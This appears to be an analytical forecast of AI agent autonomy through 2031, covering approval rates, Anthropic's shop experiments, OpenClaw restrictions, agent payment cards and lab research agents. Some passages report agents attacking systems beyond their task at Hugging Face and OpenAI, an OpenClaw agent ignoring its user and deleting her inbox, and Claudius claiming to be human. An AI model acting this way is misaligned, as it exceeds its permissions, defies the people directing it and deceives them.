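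Progress has already surprised both groups. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measured progress was only about 65% as fast as their scenario predicted, and later revised the figure to about 75%. Progress then outpaced their newer model. In August 2026, even its most aggressive version gave less than a 4% chance to the acceleration that METR's estimates implied by November. The panel's median expert predicted that by the end of 2026, AI would complete software tasks that take humans 3.4 hours with 80% success. METR measured 3.1 hours for one model before the polling had closed.

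Even a perfect forecast of what AI can do would not settle what companies will permit it to do. Lifland and colleagues define their main milestone roughly as the point at which a company would prefer a team of only AI researchers to the world's best human team working without AI. But a company could use both, and still have people approve every experiment that costs more than $1 million. The panel's definition allows the AI to cost up to five times as much as human labour, which many firms wouldn't pay.

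A forecast of permission needs a second number. For a given company,

share of work done without approval = share that agents can do reliably × share of that work the company releases.

Suppose agents can reliably do 30% of a company's work, and the company lets them do a third of that without approval. Agents then do 10% of the company's work without approval. If they become able to do 90% and the company still allows a third, the share rises to 30%. If the company becomes more cautious and allows only a ninth, the share stays at 10%, although the agents can do three times as much of the work.

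A forecast of rising autonomy based on rising capability therefore assumes that companies' willingness to hand work to agents won't fall as fast as capability rises. This is reasonable for refunds and routine programming, where a company can test the agent, limit the damage and save money. The assumption failed for airliners, where autopilots improved for decades but airlines still couldn't remove the second pilot. It could also fail if more capable agents seemed more dangerous. A company might trust a less capable agent with its email because the agent couldn't do much else, but hesitate to give the same access to one that can break into other companies' networks.

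Companies may also need time to gather evidence before they let agents act without approval, and a forecast to 2031 that ignores this delay will predict that permission too early. Suppose a company wants a year of good results before it removes an approval step, but replaces its model every six months. If it restarts the count with each new model, it will never remove the step, however good the models get. It can remove the step after a year if it counts results from earlier models, but some of its evidence will then come from a model it no longer uses.

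The same equation shows that autonomy could rise substantially even if the panel's median expert is right about 2050. If capability stayed at 30% but the company let agents do two-thirds of that work without approval instead of a third, the share of all work done without approval would double from 10% to 20%. Current surveys suggest there is some room for this, since more executives are willing to let agents handle payments than actually do so.

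### The calls for a slower pace

On September 12, 2026, the four biggest AI labs endorsed slower development of their models within nine hours of each other, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made the fullest case that weekend in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), arguing that companies must improve AI's capabilities more slowly so that safety work can keep up.

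Amodei's first reason is that AI has been advancing much faster since the summer because it increasingly helps to build its successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement. His second is that the agents that broke into Hugging Face's systems had attacked targets unrelated to their task. He fears that a more capable group of agents with similar motives could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months. He proposes putting independent evaluators inside AI companies, then having companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and finally seeking an agreement with authoritarian governments. Anthropic immediately committed to hosting such evaluators.

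Sam Altman of OpenAI called evaluators a great idea and promised to follow, and Elon Musk agreed that development needed to slow. ABC News lists competition, the profit motive and opposition from President Trump among the obstacles. Karpf (2026) objects in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public, and questions whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself. A limit on progress could protect the leading company, so Anthropic's support for a limit is weak evidence that it would lose much from it. But the leader also gives up sales if it delays a better model, and the case for slowing down doesn't depend on who makes it.

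A slower pace would affect the forecast mostly by delaying new capabilities. It would make the AI Futures Project's dates less likely, because the project assumed no substantial deliberate slowdown. It wouldn't by itself reduce the permissions of agents already in use, and companies might even grant them more, since a model that stays in service for two years builds up a longer record than one they replace after six months. About six weeks after Amodei's essay, Anthropic announced plans to make auto mode the default beyond Claude Code, so it evidently saw no conflict between slowing capability and loosening approval.

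The proposals come closest to limiting agents' autonomy inside the AI labs. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei rejects a full pause as infeasible and undesirable, but he wants legislation to include speed limits that prevent full recursive self-improvement. To comply, a lab would have to keep people directing some of the work of designing and training new agents, even if its existing agents could do it alone. The retailer's refund agent could keep paying customers as before, because it runs on a model already on sale.

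## Agents given open-ended work, and signs of a wider shift

The retailer's refund agent waits for a customer to request a refund and then handles that one request. The retailer could give it the broader job of keeping customers satisfied with returns, let it spend up to $20,000 a month on this, and have it continue until further notice. This is open-ended delegation, in which the agent gets a goal without a list of steps, has no fixed end to its work, controls money or other resources, and has standing permission to act.

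An agent with such a job would probably have more autonomy in every way that matters for the forecast. It would take most actions without anyone's approval, run for months, need access to many tools, and make some expensive or permanent decisions without review.

### How open-ended work differs from a long task

A long task can still be bounded. For example, the retailer could ask its agent to recheck all of last year's refunds for mistakes, which would take an employee several months.

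| Feature | Long but bounded task | Open-ended delegation |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Compare 50,000 refunds with the returns policy | Keep customers satisfied with returns |
| End | When the agent has checked the last refund | When the retailer stops it |
| Resources | Permission to read the records | $20,000 a month for refunds, discounts and postage |
| Permission | Covers this job only | Covers anything the agent expects to help, within the budget |

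The bounded task ends with a list of suspected mistakes, which the retailer can check before acting on them. The open-ended job never produces a finished result, so people review it only if the retailer schedules a review. In that job, the agent also has to decide which problems are worth its time and money. METR's time horizons don't measure that skill, because METR chooses the tasks.

Some real work falls between the two. Vorwerck describes an agent at the self-driving company Nuro that studies the driving system's errors, proposes a change, runs experiments and tries again. An engineer started it at 10 p.m., and by 5 a.m. it had proposed three code changes. The agent chose its own steps and used a lot of computing power. But the engineer could read the changes before using them, and he had given the agent a clear score to improve, which few goals in a shop or an office have.

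### Claude runs a shop

In 2025, Anthropic and the AI safety company Andon Labs let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. According to Anthropic's *Project Vend*, the shop was a fridge, some baskets and an iPad for self-checkout. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, researched products, set prices and dealt with customers. Andon Labs' staff restocked the shelves and posed as the wholesaler. Claudius lost money, sold tungsten cubes far below cost and at one point claimed to be a human wearing a blue blazer.

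A second phase went better. *Project Vend* (2025) describes how Anthropic switched its agent, Claudius, to newer models (Claude Sonnet 4.0, then 4.5) and gave it customer records, a web browser and a way to collect payment before ordering. Weeks with losses became rare, and the business grew to four machines in San Francisco, New York and London. Anthropic still gave Claudius no way to pay suppliers, so it had to ask a person before each purchase.

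Despite that rule, Claudius could still lose money by giving discounts, refunds and store credit. Anthropic therefore added a second agent, Seymour Cash, as chief executive and told it to enforce financial discipline. Discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items halved, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. Seymour refused over 100 requests for leniency towards customers but granted about eight times as many. Anthropic suspects that the shop became profitable despite Seymour, which ran on the same model as Claudius and shared many of its weaknesses.

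This is a reason for caution about using one agent to manage another, but it isn't strong evidence against automated reviewers like the one in Claude Code. Seymour had to judge whether a refund was good for business, which is harder than checking whether a user authorised an action and leaves more room for an overly helpful model to approve too much.

Making Claudius follow a procedure was more effective. When someone requested a product, it had to research the price and delivery time before quoting either. It then quoted higher prices and longer waits, but both were more realistic. Anthropic improved the results partly by making the job less open-ended.

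People also had to intervene when the agents made, or were about to make, bad decisions. An engineer proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, and both agents were ready to agree until another employee mentioned that a 1958 American law bans onion futures. After an employee reported shoplifting, Claudius tried to hire that employee as a security guard for $10 an hour, which is below California's minimum wage. A customer also persuaded Claudius that staff had elected someone named Mihir as the real chief executive, and the people running the experiment had to take back control.

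Colleagues who happened to be reading the messages recognised the first two problems, which no approval rule had caught. An ordinary shop's customers would have little reason to warn it about a mistake in their favour. Profits also improved partly because Anthropic's staff grew tired of pressing for deals. When reporters at the Wall Street Journal took over the testing, they found new ways to get free goods.

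Current models are much more capable than Sonnet 4.5 and would probably avoid some of these mistakes. Anthropic has also moved on to a marketplace. *Anthropic's Three Experiments Letting Claude Do Business* (2026) reports that each experiment gave Claude real money, real goods and real decisions. But the sums were small and Anthropic was trying to find failures, so the experiments are better evidence of what can go wrong with open-ended delegation than of how many businesses will try it.

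### OpenClaw and its restrictions

One user gives an always-on personal agent standing permission to act. The best-known example is OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people run on their own machines. Peter Steinberger, an Austrian developer who later joined OpenAI, released it in November 2025. It connects to apps such as WhatsApp and Slack, so a user can message it and leave it to manage her tasks, as Kaohoon International's *China Restricts OpenClaw AI Use in Government and State Firms* explains.

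The user decides which accounts to connect and what to keep for herself, and can easily give the agent more control than she intended. 3DTested's *OpenClaw AI agent craze sweeps China* reports that an OpenClaw agent ignored commands from Summer Yue, a director at Meta, when it deleted her inbox. In theory, a user can withdraw the agent's permission, but unless she can cut off its access, her instruction to stop is only another message for the agent to interpret.

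In March 2026, Chinese government agencies and state-owned companies, including the largest banks, told staff not to install OpenClaw on office computers. Bloomberg Law's *China Moves to Curb OpenClaw AI Use at Banks, State Agencies* (2026) attributes this to people familiar with the notices, some of which ordered employees to report existing installations for security checks and possible removal. The Online Citizen's *China restricts OpenClaw AI on government devices amid security concerns* (2026) reports that some restrictions covered personal phones on company networks, while others let staff use the software with prior approval.

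Approval to install an agent is different from approval of each thing it does. An employee who got permission to use OpenClaw could still have let it act alone all day. The notices reduced the range of computers and data that agents could reach but didn't set a general limit on autonomy.

Kaohoon International reports that local governments in China's major technology and manufacturing regions had been promoting OpenClaw during the previous month. The industry ministry published security guidelines and the central bank warned about AI in finance, according to Tom's Hardware's *China bans OpenClaw from government computers and issues security guidelines*. The South Korean technology companies Kakao, Naver and Karrot restricted the agent on their networks and work devices, according to Open Source For You's *China And South Korea Restrict OpenClaw Over Data And Cyber Risks*.

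The restrictions show how quickly an employer with confidential data to protect can withdraw an agent's access. Such restrictions would be harder to impose on people at home. Anthropic can change Claude Code's defaults in an update, but someone who runs an open-source agent can keep the old version or change the code. The company that supplies the agent's model could refuse to serve it, though the user might then switch to another model.

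### Agents that can pay

Payment companies are building spending tools for agents faster than customers are asking for them. In November 2026, Visa released a new version of Visa CLI, a wallet for AI agents, according to PYMNTS's *Visa Uses Payment Credentials to Verify AI Agents* (2026). Mastercard is developing similar products. But many shoppers still want to make the final click themselves, Sataua reports in *Mastercard and Visa want AI bots at checkout* (2026).

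*Mastercard Bets Shoppers Will Trust AI Agents One Purchase at a Time* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that Mastercard's chief digital officer, Pablo Fourez, expects consumers to withhold unrestricted purchasing authority from agents at first and gain confidence gradually by using them. Mastercard would profit if he is right, but the gradual path he describes resembles what happened in Claude Code, where experienced users approved everything automatically about twice as often as new ones. Trust in shopping agents may grow more slowly, because a payment is usually harder to undo than a coding mistake.

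Businesses can already choose how much authority to give AI agents. Financial technology companies offer cards that let an agent make a single transaction or draw on a recurring budget, with options in between, according to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Put Corporate Card Spending Rules to the Test* (2026). Permission for a single transaction suits a bounded task, while a recurring budget gives the agent control of money and standing permission, both features of open-ended delegation.

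The spending limit alone doesn't show how much money is at risk. If nobody notices a problem before the next review,

largest possible loss = limit per period × number of periods before a person reviews the spending.

A card that allows a single $500 purchase puts $500 at risk, while one that allows $500 a week puts $26,000 at risk if a person checks it only once a year. A limit on each purchase alone doesn't cap the total, because an agent could make a hundred purchases of $200.

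An agent can also misuse money while staying within its spending limit. If the retailer gives it $500 for packaging and it spends $400 on advertising, the card's limit would not block the unauthorised purchase. A card network could block some of these payments by restricting the kinds of shop an agent can use. It would have more trouble telling good packaging from bad, so somebody would still have to judge the purchase or accept the risk.

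These products make it easier to grant permission, but their launch doesn't show that many people have granted it. The best available figure still comes from the EY survey, in which 21% of organisations let agents initiate financial transactions.

### Research agents inside the labs

AI developers give agents some of the longest and most difficult work and publish figures about it. OpenAI's researchers use agents to write code, fix broken experiments and watch training runs. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026), people still set the research priorities, judge which ideas to pursue and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning.

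In November, OpenAI published new estimates in a second report, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that in October agents completed, without human help, 46% of the delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, success rose from 13% to 35%. The mix of tasks also changed, so some of the improvement may have come from researchers learning what to delegate.

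The 46% average hides large differences between jobs. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the process of running finished models. An employer who relied on the average to grant the same autonomy for both jobs would give agents too little for the checks and too much for the coding.

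These are mostly bounded tasks, even when they are long. In September, OpenAI said it had built an automated "research intern", which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI's next goal, an automated AI researcher by March 2028, would be closer to open-ended delegation, although the company says this system would also work under human supervision.

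Each hour of agents' work is already getting less supervision. In October, agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day. A researcher who spent eight hours only supervising them could give each agent workday about 84 minutes of attention, and in practice she has other work to do. Some of the running time needs little attention, such as hours spent waiting for an experiment, so this doesn't show that supervision is inadequate. But if agents' running time doubles again and researchers' hours don't, each hour of agents' work will get at most half as much human attention, even if no one changes a permission setting.

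Anthropic instead measures how much work Claude leads. It estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. The Rundown AI explains that "leading" means completing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision. In one example, Claude had a goal but no list of steps. It diagnosed a broken data pipeline, repaired it and tested the repair, then asked an engineer whether to put the fix into use, which it didn't have standing permission to do itself.

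The 26% therefore can't be read as the share of research that Claude does without approval. The index also relies partly on ratings that Claude generated, and it weights tasks by how long they would take people, so it is a poor measure of their importance. According to Globaia's summary of an outside assessment by METR, Anthropic's faster progress comes mainly from AI helping researchers. METR concluded that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely on its own.

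Research agents can lose permissions after a security incident, as happened at OpenAI after the Hugging Face break-in. On July 20, OpenAI found that agents had compromised its own research systems. It temporarily shut down the service in which training ran, then restored it with many more restrictions. On August 7, it moved its Astra model into more secure environments because of early evidence that the model might have critical hacking abilities.

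Over the next week, the computing power used for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, while the amount used for other models rose by 17.2%. The increase offset about 85% of the decrease, which implies that the total fell by only about 2%. OpenAI had restricted the Astra-class models, and researchers moved much of the computing power to other models. After an accident involving a customer-service agent, a company could similarly restrict that agent and give its work to another.

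### Signs to watch until 2031

The following signs would help show whether cases like these are part of a wider shift. The thresholds are this forecast's own, and no developer, insurer or regulator has adopted them. A serious incident is one that causes a death or at least $100 million in losses, and in which the deployer or an official investigation finds that an agent's action was a main cause.

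| Sign | Reading in late 2026 | Gain by December 2031 | Loss by December 2031 | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product defaults | Most interactive Claude Code sessions start with an automated reviewer instead of permission prompts | Three leading developers let office agents send messages or make payments by default without a person's approval | Two leading developers restore human approval for routine actions and keep it for a year | Users and employers can change the default |
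| Unapproved irreversible actions | 0.8% of calls in Anthropic's sample were irreversible, but nobody knows how many lacked approval | The unapproved share of irreversible actions rises at least 10 percentage points among the same deployers | The share falls at least 10 points | A harmless reminder email and a ruinous payment each count as one action |
| Spending limits | 21% of organisations in EY's survey let agents initiate transactions, and typical limits are unknown | 40% let agents complete payments alone, and the median monthly limit has doubled after inflation | Under 10% let agents complete payments alone | "Initiate" may mean filling in a form, and a limit per purchase may have no cap on the total |
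| Length of standing mandates | Card products range from one transaction to a recurring budget, and typical lengths are unknown | Most business agents that can spend money keep that permission for 90 days or more before a person renews it | Most get permission for one purchase or one day at a time | A long mandate may cover only trivial sums, and people may renew it without looking |
| Insurance without a human-approval condition | Several specialist policies rely on testing and monitoring, while some ordinary policies exclude AI | Five of the ten largest American commercial insurers explicitly cover agents' unapproved actions | Five exclude those actions or require a person to approve payments and contracts | Insurers may file exclusions they never use, or pay few claims under generous-looking policies |
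| Regulators accepting automated review | Laws on hiring, credit and health care often require a human decision or a right to human review | Two of the EU, the UK, the US and China accept an automated reviewer in place of a required person in a high-risk field | Two newly require a person to approve each action in a field where agents could act alone in 2026 | The change may affect few decisions, or nobody may enforce it |
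| Permissions after a serious incident | After three of four smaller but well-documented failures, the lasting change was narrower access | Most affected deployers restore the agent's earlier permissions within six months | Most still require human approval for that kind of action a year later | Work may move to another agent, and companies may announce restrictions but not their removal |
| Open-ended research in AI labs | Claude led 26% of Anthropic's research and development work, under supervision | A leading lab lets agents choose experiments and spend 10% of its research computing power without prior approval | Leading labs require approval for tasks that agents now start alone | An agent can lead a task without deciding whether the task is worth doing |

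The thresholds are deliberately far from today's readings. With 1,754 respondents, chance alone could move EY's 21% by about two points either way, and a change in the wording or the sample could move it much further, as KPMG's erratic figures suggest. A sign that ends up between its two thresholds is best read as showing no clear change in that aspect of autonomy.

The signs can also conflict. Developers might make automated review the default everywhere, while the automated reviewers refer almost every payment and outgoing message to a person for approval. Agents would then gain autonomy by the first sign and could lose it by the second. The second deserves more weight because it covers the actions that can do lasting harm. A change in spending limits or standing mandates is also strong evidence, since someone has to accept a possible loss to grant them.

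Insurance and regulation are less direct signs, because an insurer can offer cover that few companies buy, and a regulator can allow automated review in a field where employers still use human reviewers. They are more useful as early warnings of changes in what companies let agents do.

The incident sign may never be usable, because a qualifying incident may never happen. A single incident would also be weak evidence, because the response may depend on the cause. Deployers might restore permissions quickly after a software fault with an obvious fix, but take years to do so after an agent deliberately deceived its supervisors.

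### What outsiders can check

Outsiders can already check product defaults by reading the documentation or installing the software. They can also read laws, regulators' guidance, and many of the standard exclusions that American insurers file with states. The terms of specialist insurance policies are harder to get because insurers negotiate some of them privately. Card companies advertise the kinds of spending authority they sell, but not how many customers choose each one.

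Most evidence about how agents are actually used is private. Only developers have logs that cover irreversible actions across thousands of customers, and even those logs miss some approvals. Card issuers and deployers hold the records of spending limits and mandates. Outsiders can read a company's announcement after an incident, but only the deployer can show what its agent is allowed to do a year later.

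For research agents, developers have started to publish some of this information. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes regular figures on how much research AI performs, how well people can oversee agents and intervene, and how the company divides its computing power. Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators verify them. The figures on oversight would be the most useful for this forecast, because the share of work that AI performs can rise while people still make every important decision.

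Giving evaluators access doesn't guarantee that the public will see the evidence. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR was free to share its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to avoid helping other developers move faster. That is a plausible reason to hide research methods, but it would be a weak one for hiding how many irreversible actions went ahead without human approval, because a developer could publish that number each year for a fixed group of customers without revealing how it trains its models.
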